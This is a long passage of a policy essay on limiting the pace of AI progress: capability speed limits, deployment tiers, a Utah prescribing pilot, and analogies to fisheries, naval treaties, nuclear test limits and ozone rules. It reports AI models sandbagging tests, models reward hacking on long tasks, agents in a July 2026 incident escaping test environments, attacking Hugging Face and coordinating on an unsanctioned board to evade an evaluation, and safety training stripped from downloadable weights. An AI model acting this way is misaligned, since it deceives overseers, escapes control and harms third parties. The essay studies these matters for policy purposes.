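AI companies normally want high test scores because they attract customers, but a limit on how fast scores may rise would give companies a reason to want low ones. A company could run official tests with poor software and little compute, or train the model to fail certain questions. A model that recognised a test might also underperform without the company intending it.

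Hiding capability is harder to sustain under a speed limit than under a threshold. A company that hides 10 points can stay below a threshold until its real score is 10 points above it. Under a limit of 5 points a quarter, hiding 10 points gives the company two extra quarters' allowance, but only once. If its real gain is 10 points every quarter, it has to hide 5 more points each time, and after two years it would be hiding 40. Customers would probably notice that the model they used was far better than the one in the official results, unless the company kept the better model to itself.

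The company could also inflate its starting score so that later gains look smaller. Models already inflate some scores without being told to. According to Metavert, METR judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours illegitimate, because the models had found ways to score without doing the work. If testers catch such tricks in a new model but missed them in the old one, progress will look slower than it was. Lifland and colleagues suggest including private benchmarks in the index, which makes it harder to prepare a model to score too high or too low.

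Even if every company is honest, a test can saturate. Once a model scores 100%, the test can't measure further progress, so a limit based on it wouldn't register how much the next model improved. METR's tasks are close to saturation, since even the enlarged set has relatively few that the latest models fail. Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks to its index, but the new ones may change the measured rate of progress. Whoever chose them would therefore have some control over how fast companies could advance, and every company would lobby for the tests on which it had improved least.

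### Whether the measured rate can carry a rule

A speed limit has one large advantage over limits on inputs, which is that it is harder to evade. A company can get around a cap on training compute with better algorithms, better data or longer reasoning, but the gains from all of these count towards measured capability. If the measurement is right, the second premise of the argument for a limit is therefore nearly true by definition. The company can still store up unused chips and ideas. If it could gain 10 points a quarter and the rule allows 5, it could have a backlog of up to 20 points after a year.

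Measurement is the main weakness of such a limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers public models, sometimes long after their release, and omits some because METR lacks the capacity to test them. A regulator would need results for unreleased models within weeks. Even with those results, it could probably distinguish a doubling in the rate of progress from normal progress, but not a 20% increase. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the study behind the ECI, found that the index can detect rapid accelerations, but the study tested the simple case in which the acceleration starts at a single moment, and a gradual one would be harder to detect.

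Companies would also need a way to comply with the limit. Slowing compute growth would be enough if *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* is right, but its model rules out a takeoff driven by software alone, which is one of the main things a speed limit is meant to guard against.

Measured capability is moderately linked to danger. Like a compute cap, a general speed limit gives some protection against dangers nobody has listed, and it gives defenders and safety researchers more time at every level of capability. But it slows harmless progress as much as dangerous progress, and a company that obeys it will still reach a level where its models are unsafe.

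Lifland and colleagues propose a more modest use for the index. The government would measure capability regularly and adjust its compute limits based on the results, requiring companies to move more chips away from research if progress was too fast. An error of a few points would make the compute limit slightly too strict or too loose for a while, but no company would have to lock away a finished model because of a statistical correction.

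## How widely a model is deployed

A regulator can also limit how widely a model is deployed without limiting its capability. Governments and companies tried this several times in 2026.

### Five things to limit

Deployment breadth has five parts, and each can grow while a rule holds the others still.

| Part | Example of a limit | A way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | At most 10,000 people | Several people share an account |
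| Organisations | Only approved security firms | An approved firm does the work for others |
| Kinds of task | No help with hacking | A user disguises a forbidden task as a permitted one |
| Permissions to act | The model may draft a payment but not send it | A clerk approves every draft without reading it |
| Copies running at once | At most 5,000 agents | Each agent gets its own helpers |

Companies could already evade a limit on the number of agents by having each agent delegate work to others. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has a mode that does this, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. A company allowed to run 5,000 agents could give each of them ten helpers and still report 5,000. A regulator could instead limit the total compute that running copies use, though a more efficient model would do more work within the same limit.

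### Harms that grow with breadth

Misuse grows with the number of users, but not always in proportion. Suppose one user in a million would deliberately cause a disaster with a certain model.

| Users | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 99.995% |
| 5 million | 99.3% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1% |

When one successful misuse is enough to cause the harm, cutting users from 10 million to 5 million barely reduces the risk, and only a drastic restriction helps. With ordinary fraud, each criminal adds some damage, so halving the number of users roughly halves the harm. Vetting users can reduce harm by more than these figures suggest, because the company can turn away some of the dangerous ones.

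Wide use of a single model also makes failures happen together. Suppose 100 banks screen payments with software that has a 1% chance of failing each day. If every bank uses different software, about one fails on an average day, and the chance that ten or more fail together is less than one in a million. If all 100 rely on the same AI model, and the failures come from a fault in that model, there is a 1% chance each day that they all fail at once. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but a failure of the shared model could stop payments across a country. Limiting one model's share of an industry would address this, but limiting its total number of users might not.

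Economic disruption depends more on how many tasks AI does and how many copies are running than on how many people use it. One manager with 10,000 agents could replace more staff than 10,000 people who each ask a chatbot for advice. If a government raised a limit on copies gradually, workers would have longer to adapt, but customers would wait longer for better or cheaper products and services.

A model with no customers can still be stolen, since a thief needs only one copy of the weights. A company can also lose control of a model that nobody outside it has used, as happened to OpenAI in July.

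### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable research model that it never meant to release. METR's investigation found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned, trying to work out how to get past a common hacking evaluation.

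The research model had no customers, so limits on users or client organisations could not have prevented its part in the attack. Limits on how many copies OpenAI ran, and on what those copies could access, might have prevented it. But developers run evaluations before deployment, so such limits would have come too late if they took effect only at deployment.

The incident also complicates the case for longer testing, because testing means running the model, often on dangerous tasks, and every run carries some state hazard. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to solve the problem. A rule requiring more tests should therefore also limit the copies and connections testers use.

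The same goes for a company that runs thousands of agents on its own research, where the number of customers is zero however many agents it runs. Suppose it runs 20,000, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per day of doing something seriously harmful. If the agents act independently, the chance of at least one such event in 30 days is 45%, compared with 6% for 2,000 agents.

But agents that communicate aren't independent. The agents in July shared messages and files, so one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others. Separating agents into small groups that can't reach one another might reduce the danger more than a modest cut in their number would, though it would somewhat limit the work they can do together.

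### Access tiers for strong models

In June 2026, the US government decided who could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after unveiling them, to comply with an order that barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later, on 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

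On the same day, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol but made it available only to customers the government had approved. According to Nolan, officials had found capabilities in it similar to those that led to the restrictions on Anthropic. The approved organisations could also get versions with relaxed safeguards. OpenAI complied but said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. According to Quartz (2026), the government approved a broad release in July, about two weeks after the announcement.

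The staged rollout therefore delayed wide use by about two weeks. It didn't stop OpenAI from running the model itself, and Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face that month.

Critics doubted that the restrictions made anyone safer. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones (the Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026)). If Stamos is right, attackers could have used another model. Restricting one model prevents little misuse unless its rivals are weaker or equally restricted. The selection of customers was also opaque, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes widespread uncertainty about the "trusted partner" programme that gave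 companies early access.

The companies have since built more permanent tiers. Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, because the skills used to find and fix a flaw can also be used to exploit it. Security teams can apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models with fewer blocks, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). OpenAI has two tiers for defensive security work, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. OpenAI added GPT-6-Cyber in November, and even Daybreak Red customers need further approval to use it (TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026)).

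These tiers limit both which organisations can use a model and which tasks they can use it for. The argument for them is that defenders get the strongest tools before attackers do. An earlier Anthropic programme of this kind, Project Glasswing, helped uncover more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). But when Anthropic launched a wider effort, it conceded that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough (Anthropic, 2026). A head start helps only defenders who get access and have the staff to use it, so a very narrow tier can leave much of the world's software undefended when the capability spreads.

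Narrow access can also put a model where its mistakes would do the most damage. Suppose a model's only customer is an electricity company that lets it switch parts of the grid on and off. Measured by the number of users and organisations, this deployment is about as narrow as possible, yet one error could cut off power to millions of people. The few infrastructure providers that got Mythos 5 in June run systems that many people depend on. A regulator who approves only trustworthy customers lowers the risk of misuse, but still has to ask what those customers will let the model do.

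### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah limits a single product's users, tasks and permissions and loosens the limits in stages. In October 2026 Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults. The system can choose only from approved topical treatments and doesn't handle severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

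1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out.
2. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions daily.
3. After that, a physician checks a sample each week.

Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. At 96%, a physician would disagree with about four of the first 100 and could change them before the prescriptions went out. In the second stage, the physician would catch them only afterward, and in the third would miss many of them. That may be acceptable for acne cream, since a choice the physician disagrees with may still be harmless. It would be much harder to accept for drugs with dangerous side effects.

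Small deployment stages usually don't reveal rare harms. If one patient in 10,000 has a serious reaction that a physician would have foreseen, the chance of seeing even one case in a 500-patient pilot is about 5%. A pilot of that size can show that serious errors aren't common, but detecting rare ones requires wider use.

Unlike a waiting period, a stage based on the number of patients can't end before the evidence exists. An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions, requires physicians to review the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards (Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*). The pilot spent at least its first five months in the first phase (Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). A 60-day wait would have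 ended long before then, however few patients had signed up. But a company could still rush through a stage by enrolling easy cases, so the state would also need to check who the patients were.

The consumer group Public Citizen objects to the whole pattern, and its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) warns that human review in such pilots becomes episodic instead of continuous. This is a fair description, but episodic review is also how the pilots save physicians' time. The dispute is about how much evidence should justify each reduction in review. For now, the company supplies much of that evidence in monthly reports on patient numbers and outcomes, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

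### A general scheme for tiers

Utah can tailor its limits to one product, but a regulator of frontier models would need a rule that covers many. Toh and Jain (2026) propose a three-tier rule in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*.

| Tier | Purpose | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learning | Anyone, even anonymously, with downloadable weights |
| 2 | Research and development | Registration, identity checks and records of use, which become stricter as capability rises |
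| 3 | Frontier work | Vetted organisations only, with full logs and no downloads |

A regulator would score each system from 1 to 3 on capability, autonomy, the stakes of the field it works in, and its intended use and safety record. The system's tier is the highest of the four scores:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S).

A moderately capable tutoring system that works for long periods with authority to act on its own might score 2 for capability, 3 for autonomy, 1 for its field and 1 for its use. Its average is 1.75, but it goes into Tier 3 because the highest score sets the tier. This prevents a low-risk purpose from offsetting the danger of letting the system act on its own. The electricity company's model would also be in Tier 3, however few customers it had.

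Toh and Jain would have an independent body assign the tiers, because tiers that developers assign themselves lack outside verification. That body would also set the exact cut-offs, which companies would fight over hardest. Toh and Jain accept that the scheme would concentrate powerful AI in fewer hands. The tiers determine who besides the developer may have a capability, so they do little to limit the developer's own agents. The scheme limits those only through a separate ceiling, above which nobody should build a system at all.

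### Downloadable weights

A company that hosts a model can later narrow its deployment by suspending a user, withdrawing a permission or switching the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. If the company publishes the weights, it can't do any of this to downloaded copies, so deployment can only widen, whatever a regulator later learns about the model.

People who download a model can also remove its limits on tasks. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, one of Meta's downloadable models, with less than $200 of compute. So a regulator who tested the original has learned little about the modified versions that other people will run. Download figures also don't show how many people use a model, since one person can download it and pass it on to thousands.

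Openness has benefits, including independent research, private use and less dependence on a few companies. For weak models these can easily outweigh the risks. But publishing a frontier model's weights needs a higher standard of evidence than selling access, because nobody can undo publication. A staged rollout could put publication last, after months of hosted use had shown how people misuse the model. This wouldn't help if another developer published an equally capable model first, and Toh and Jain expect some developers to publish regardless.

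### When slower research means wider use

Rules that move compute from research to customers widen deployment as a side effect. In Dean and Larsen's example, the share of compute for customers grows to 2.48 times its former level, while the share for research of all kinds falls to 0.44 times its former level.

Whether this makes a typical month more dangerous depends on where the danger comes from. Let x be the share of state hazard that comes from customers' use, with the rest coming from AI agents inside the company. If each part is proportional to the compute behind it, the shift multiplies the monthly state hazard by

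2.48x + 0.44(1 − x).

| Share of state hazard from customers' use | Monthly state hazard after the shift |
|---|---|
| 80% | 2.1 times as high |
| 27% | Unchanged |
| 20% | 15% lower |

Someone who mainly fears misuse would therefore expect the rule to double the monthly hazard, while someone who mainly fears loss of control inside a company would expect a small fall. They could disagree about the rule even if they agreed on every fact about the company's operations. The calculation leaves out the extra months that AI spends at each level, as well as step hazard, which the slower research may reduce. It also treats all customer compute as equally risky, though a customer that summarises more documents adds much less danger than one that runs more agents with access to bank accounts.

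Given that difference, a regulator could soften the conflict by letting the company use the freed chips to serve customers only with models that have narrow permissions, or only with older models that have a long safety record. But the company would earn less this way than from its newest agents, so it would have more reason to resist the research cap.

Someone who fears misuse should want identity checks and task limits on the strongest hosted models, and should support a research cap only if it comes with them. Someone who fears loss of control should care more about how many agents a company runs for itself and what those agents can access. Customer tiers do little to address that fear, and may hide a model's behaviour from outsiders who could have noticed a problem. Both people have reason to oppose downloadable frontier weights, because no one could screen the users or switch the model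 off.

### What outsiders can see, and what a limit slows

Auditors could check a company's counts of users and organisations against its billing records. Permissions are harder to observe, because customers connect models to their own software and the developer may not know what that software controls.

A company's internal use of a model is the hardest to see. Hugging Face detected and contained the July intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests, so even the company running the agents had missed what they were doing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks outside investigators need to run the models themselves, see complete transcripts, and interview staff. A regulator trying to limit internal copies would need some of that access all the time.

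The second premise, that the limit slows capability, mostly fails for a limit on how widely a model is deployed, because the company can use its spare chips for research. The limit does delay a capability's arrival in the wider world, but reliably only while no comparable model is available elsewhere. That delay is itself valuable against misuse and correlated failures. The limit does nothing about theft, and it reduces the risk from a company's own agents only if the rule counts those agents as part of the deployment.

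## Rate controls on other technologies

Companies have worked under most of the AI limits described so far for a few months at most, which is too short to show how they would adapt over years. Governments have much longer experience of limiting fishing, warships, nuclear tests and chemicals, and of allowing drugs and driverless cars to be released in stages.

### Halibut: limits on effort and limits on catch

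A government that wants to protect a stock of fish can limit the catch itself or the effort that goes into it, meaning the number of boats or the time they spend fishing. The Faroe Islands chose effort. *Fisheries management as a Stackelberg Evolutionary Game* describes their scheme of 1996, which limited days at sea to protect cod, haddock and saithe. Roughly,

catch = boats × days × catch per boat per day,

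so a limit on days works only as long as the other two factors hold still. If better gear raised each boat's daily catch by 5% a year, the same boats would take 63% more fish after ten years, without spending an extra day at sea.

In Alaska, managers limited the total catch of Pacific halibut, but not the catch of each boat, and closed the season when the fleet reached the limit. Gear was cheap, so more boats kept joining. Hartley and Fina report in *Changes in Fleet Capacity Following the Introduction of Individual Vessel Quotas* that seasons shrank even when the catch limit held steady or rose, until many areas opened for only 24 hours at a time. For example, if each boat lands 5,000 pounds a day and the limit is 40 million pounds, 2,000 boats reach it in four days and 4,000 boats reach it in two.

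Every captain therefore had to fish as fast as possible. The North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Twenty-Year Review of the Pacific Halibut and Sablefish* (2016) lists the results of this "derby": crowded fishing grounds, lost gear, wasted fish, gluts at the processing plants, and low prices for fish that mostly had to be frozen.

In 1995 the US government divided the catch limit into individual quotas. Each owner received shares, and the year's quota in pounds was

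quota = catch limit × (owner's shares / all shares).

An owner with 0.1% of the shares in an area with a limit of 10 million pounds could land 10,000 pounds at any time in an eight-month season. Exceeding that amount by up to 10% reduced the owner's quota for the next year, and exceeding it by more brought penalties. Owners could no longer get more fish by fishing faster. According to the Council, the share of possible days on which the fleet fished rose from about 1% to between 68% and 75%. *Design Features of a Catch Share Plan for Commercial Halibut and Sablefish* reports that by 2010 the number of halibut boats had fallen from 2,057 to 1,090, and those boats landed 99% of the limit.

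One southern area kept its one-day fishing openings in 1995. Officials expected the main commercial fleet there to exceed its allowance in the first ten hours, so they also limited how much each boat could land per trip (Federal Register, 1995).

The quotas did less for the fish. The *1995 Annual Report* of the IPHC, which sets the catch limits, describes a halibut population still in decline and the smallest harvest in 11 years. Individual quotas divide up a catch limit without lowering it. *Effects of Management Tactics on Meeting Conservation Objectives*, a study of fisheries in western North America, found that fleets with only a shared limit also generally stayed within their targets. Conservation depended on whether the limit followed scientific advice and whether officials enforced it.

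A cap on compute resembles a limit on fishing effort, because better algorithms get more capability from each operation, just as better gear gets more fish from the same effort. A limit on measured capability resembles a limit on catch. The derby is a reason not to give the whole AI industry one shared allowance of research compute, since each company would hurry to use it before its rivals did. The analogy is imperfect because one company's discovery can spread to every rival, whereas a fish that one crew lands is gone for the others. The danger from AI may also depend mostly on the single strongest model, while a fish stock depends on the total catch.

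Officials based the quota shares on landings from 1984 to 1990 and ignored later years, so nobody could gain a bigger share by fishing harder once limits looked likely. If a regulator announced that it would base compute allowances on next year's usage, companies would have an incentive to buy more chips.

### Warships built up to the ceiling

In 1922 the US, Britain, France, Italy and Japan agreed in Washington to limit their navies. The stated aims of the treaty, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament (1922)*, were to help keep the peace and to reduce "the burdens of competition in armament". According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan's chief delegate saw that limits on Japan's fleet would also oblige the Americans to shrink theirs.

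The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships, mainly battleships, and limited any new battleship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025) puts the tonnage to be scrapped at more than 1.6 million. Size and guns largely determined a battleship's strength, and a navy could hardly hide a ship that spent years in a shipyard.

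Tonnage limits still had to specify which weight counted. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, which the same powers negotiated in London in 1930, counted a submarine's war equipment toward its official tonnage but not its fuel, lubricating oil, fresh water or ballast. Exclusions like these give designers a reason to move weight into the excluded categories.

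The Washington negotiators couldn't agree on totals for smaller warships. Naval Gazing (2018) recounts that the dispute became so heated that they dropped any limit on the number or combined tonnage of these ships. They kept only a ceiling of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns for each ship, based on an existing British class. Navies soon built cruisers right up to this ceiling, and it became the standard that everyone had to match. Britain wanted 70 cruisers to police its empire and had no legal limit on their number, but it could not afford 70 of the new size. Weapons and Warfare describes Britain's later attempts to lower the ceiling, in 1927 and 1930.

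The treaty limited aircraft carriers separately. The US and Britain could each have 135,000 tons of carriers and Japan 81,000, with no more than 27,000 tons per ship. That allowed five full-size carriers each for the US and Britain, and three for Japan. A carrier could have at most ten 8-inch guns, to prevent countries from adding a flight deck to a battleship and classifying it as a carrier. The treaty also allowed countries to convert some other ships into carriers, and the US converted an unfinished battlecruiser into the *Saratoga*.

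The treaty got rid of many battleships and stopped the race to build bigger ones for over a decade, but it did not keep the peace. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in December 1934, left the next naval conference in January 1936, and in 1937 refused a proposed 14-inch limit on battleship guns.

The nearest AI equivalent is a cap on the compute of a single training run. If the naval pattern holds, companies would train models up to the cap and use their remaining chips for whatever was not limited, such as further training runs or running more copies of their models. The legal thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations could also become design targets, though companies might equally stay just below them to avoid extra duties. The comparison is weakest on the link between size and strength, because naval engineers improved what they could do with 35,000 tons much more slowly than AI researchers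 improve what they can do with 10^26 operations.

### Nuclear tests and the 150-kiloton limit

In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty was meant to prevent or at least restrain the development of very powerful weapons, according to a US ambassador quoted in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990).

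Accounts differ on how the leaders arrived at 150 kilotons. Timerbaev (2007), a member of the Soviet delegation, repeats in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* a former American official's remark at a reception that the US military wanted 600 kilotons and Henry Kissinger brought the figure down to 200 and then 150. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) write in *The Politics of Verification* that the American figure rose from 75 to 100 and then to 150, because the defense secretary would accept nothing lower. They think the US chose 150 mainly because it would hardly affect its weapons programme.

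Both countries had nearly finished developing their most powerful warheads by then, according to Timerbaev. The treaty also took effect only in 1976, and van der Vink and Paine report that the US used the interval to test designs at two to seven times the limit. Those tests gave it the data it needed for the next generation of missile warheads.

To measure Soviet tests from abroad, American seismologists used the formula

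m = A + B log q + bias correction,

where m is the strength of the seismic waves, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B come from explosions of known yield. The Americans had calibrated it mainly in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy. In 1965 they exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, also transmits waves well, so the formula made Soviet tests look too large. In 1977 a US scientific panel accepted that the estimates needed correcting but recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

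Random error added to the problem. Officials described the seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning 95% of readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Better methods could reduce the factor to about 1.3. The table gives the chance that a test would appear to be a violation, assuming the bias has been removed.

| True yield | Reads above 150 kilotons, factor of 2 | Reads above 150 kilotons, factor of 1.3 |
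|---|---|---|
| 100 kilotons | 13% | 0.1% |
| 150 kilotons | 50% | 50% |
| 200 kilotons | 79% | 98% |
| 300 kilotons | 97.5% | Over 99.9% |

No matter how good the instruments are, a test exactly at the limit will appear to exceed it half the time. A country has to stay well below the limit to avoid accusations, and anyone who wants to accuse it will always find a suspicious reading. Under the treaty, one or two slight, accidental breaches a year did not count as violations, because designers can't predict a yield exactly.

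To correct the bias, the treaty required each country to give the other the true yields of some past tests, which seismologists could use to calibrate their formulas. This exchange would happen only after both countries ratified the treaty. The US Senate delayed ratification, partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough, so the data that would have eased their doubts did not arrive until 1988.

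The Reagan administration preferred to measure yields by burying a cable about ten metres from the explosion, where the shock wave would crush it. In a 1988 demonstration in Nevada, this method put the yield of an American test at 155 to 163 kilotons. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismologists, using the seismic method the Americans had dismissed, got 140 kilotons, which was the planned yield. Van der Vink and Paine argue that American officials exaggerated the uncertainty because they didn't want a complete test ban. Their account is partisan, but the Senate committee also concluded in 1990 that there had been no major Soviet violations. The Senate approved the treaty that September, with new rules that allowed inspections of tests above 35 kilotons and shock-wave measurements of tests above 50.

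By then the US had carried out about 220 tests with the limit in place, and the Soviet Union about 278. Both countries very probably complied, but the limit did little to slow weapons development. More accurate missiles had reduced the need for huge warheads, and the committee found that tests below 150 kilotons could meet most needs.

For AI, the closest match is a limit on measured capability, since testers also infer what they care about from indirect signals. But seismologists had an easier job. Both sides agreed on what a kiloton was and argued only about how to estimate it, whereas capability indexes have no agreed unit. To cheat by making a 300-kiloton explosion look like 35, the Soviet Union would have had to spend years and hundreds of millions of dollars digging a vast underground cavity. A company could train a model to fail a test for far less, and the model, unlike a bomb, might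 recognise that it is being tested.

The treaty did not cover explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals. A second treaty applied the same 150-kiloton limit to them, because a "peaceful" device is essentially the same as a weapon. Exempting safety research from a compute cap raises a similar difficulty.

### Ozone: scheduled cuts that governments could revise

In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve their production and consumption of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. They also agreed to freeze production and consumption of three halons, which were used in fire extinguishers. These chemicals destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Officials could count tonnes at factories and ports much more easily than they could measure leaks from millions of refrigerators.

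The chemicals don't all do the same damage, so the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer (1987)* weights each one. A country's total for a group of chemicals is

L = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …,

where q is the number of tonnes of a chemical and w its ozone damage per tonne compared with CFC-11. CFC-113 has a weight of 0.8, so 125 tonnes of it count the same as 100 tonnes of CFC-11. Manufacturers can switch between the two, but they gain nothing by switching to the more harmful one.

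The treaty's greatest strength was probably its revision procedure. Experts regularly assess the evidence, and governments can then tighten the cuts for chemicals already on the list without every country having to ratify the change. In London in 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production in developed countries by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London* (1990) and *Adjustments agreed in 1992 in Copenhagen* (1992) both cite the expert assessments as the basis for the changes. Governments can also revise the weights. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* lowered the weight of methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6.

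Adding a new chemical takes longer because countries have to ratify the addition. They agreed to control bromochloromethane in 1999, and the change took effect in 2002, according to UNEP's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*.

Manufacturers switched to other chemicals. One family of substitutes, the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), doesn't harm the ozone layer but strongly warms the climate, and governments later added HFCs to the treaty too. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Saving the Planet by Degrees* (2021) reports that the Antarctic ozone hole has stopped growing and should recover substantially by around the middle of this century, so even a very successful limit can take decades to reach its final target.

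A regulator could copy this design by capping research compute, tightening the cap on a schedule, and weighting each kind of work by how much capability it adds. An operation spent on reinforcement learning might count three times as much as one spent on pretraining if it added three times as much capability. But nobody has a reliable figure for how much capability an operation adds, and any estimate would change as algorithms improved. By contrast, chemists can calculate how much ozone a tonne of CFC-113 destroys, and later inventions don't change that figure.

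### Drugs and driverless cars: permission in stages

Drug regulators limit how many people may take a new medicine while there is little evidence about it. The first trial usually includes 20 to 100 people and checks for obvious harm. A second trial, of up to several hundred patients, tests whether the drug seems to work and at what dose. A third may include 300 to 3,000. After approval, anyone with a prescription can take the drug, and doctors continue to report side effects.

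The last stage is necessary because even a trial of 3,000 patients can easily miss a rare harm, and so could Utah's much smaller prescribing pilot. The company usually has a strong reason to finish its trials quickly, since it can't sell the drug until the regulator approves it.

California uses miles instead of patients. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that the state adopted in April 2026:

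1. The company tests its vehicles with a safety driver on board.
2. It tests them without a driver.
3. It applies to deploy them commercially.

Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy trucks, and the company has to prepare a safety case. If problems appear, the state can limit a fleet's size or where, how fast and in what weather it drives. Companies that want to run robotaxis must also meet the state utilities commission's separate requirements (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

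Driving the required mileage can reveal common faults but provides almost no information about the death rate. On American roads, about one person dies for every 80 million miles driven. A driverless truck with ten times that death rate would still have a 94% chance of completing 500,000 miles without killing anyone. This is a good reason for the state to collect figures on hard braking and system failures, which occur often enough to learn from.

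Companies also adapted by working in other states. Until this year, California barred driverless vehicles of more than 10,000 pounds. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that driverless trucking meanwhile advanced significantly in states such as Texas. It is too early to tell whether California's new rules make the roads safer.

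Staged permission corresponds most closely to a limit on how widely a company deploys a model, and the Utah pilot already works this way. Staged permission fits frontier models less well. Patients in a trial can't copy the drug, and a fleet of 100 test cars can't multiply, but a thief who steals a model's weights can run as many copies as the available chips allow. AI companies can also use a model for research on its successor long before customers have access, whereas drug companies don't use an experimental drug to design the next one. A staged scheme for AI would have to treat that research as a separate stage.

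### What carries over to AI

In all these cases except the staged permissions, people shifted to whatever the rule didn't restrict. Fishing crews bought more boats, navies built cruisers, weapons designers learned more from smaller tests, and manufacturers changed chemicals. Limits can still help, because some substitutes are much less harmful than what they replace, as HFCs were for the ozone layer. Before capping one input to AI, a regulator should therefore ask where the effort will go next and whether that is better or worse.

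A long gap between announcing a limit and enforcing it can also defeat much of its purpose, as happened with the nuclear tests before 1976. Most of the draft SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, which would give companies time to finish their largest training runs first. Alaska's refusal to count landings after 1990 is a simple way to guard against a related kind of rush.

The Montreal Protocol is the best argument for making a rule revisable from the start. Its first cuts were modest, and governments could tighten them as the evidence improved. The test-ban treaty shows the risk of making better measurement depend on political approval. An AI agreement could avoid that problem by having companies share test results and compute records before the limits take effect.

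AI would need a much faster version of the procedure, however. Governments took 33 months to make their first revision to the Montreal cuts. If algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, as Ho of Epoch AI estimates, the compute needed for a given capability would fall more than 500-fold in that time. AI models also help researchers find better algorithms, so regulators could have less and less time for each revision. They could write a default into the rule, such as a cap that falls every month unless officials vote to change it. Companies would then have a reason to supply evidence for a higher cap, and delays would not automatically loosen the limit.

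## What each rule holds fixed, and how rules combine

The history of other limits can't be used to rank the AI rules, but a formal model can at least compare them on the same assumptions. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* does this for six rules.

### Six rules in one scenario

Gan's imaginary company divides its compute among customers (45%), capabilities research (50%) and safety research (5%), and its total compute doubles every six months. The scenario starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI beats top human experts at nearly every intellectual task. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. Both figures come from a worked example by Lifland and colleagues, not from measurement. Three quarters of the risk falls in the last three months.

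Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which protects against every later AI model as well as the current one:

monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S).

Adding 0.69 to S therefore halves the hazard. Each month S grows by

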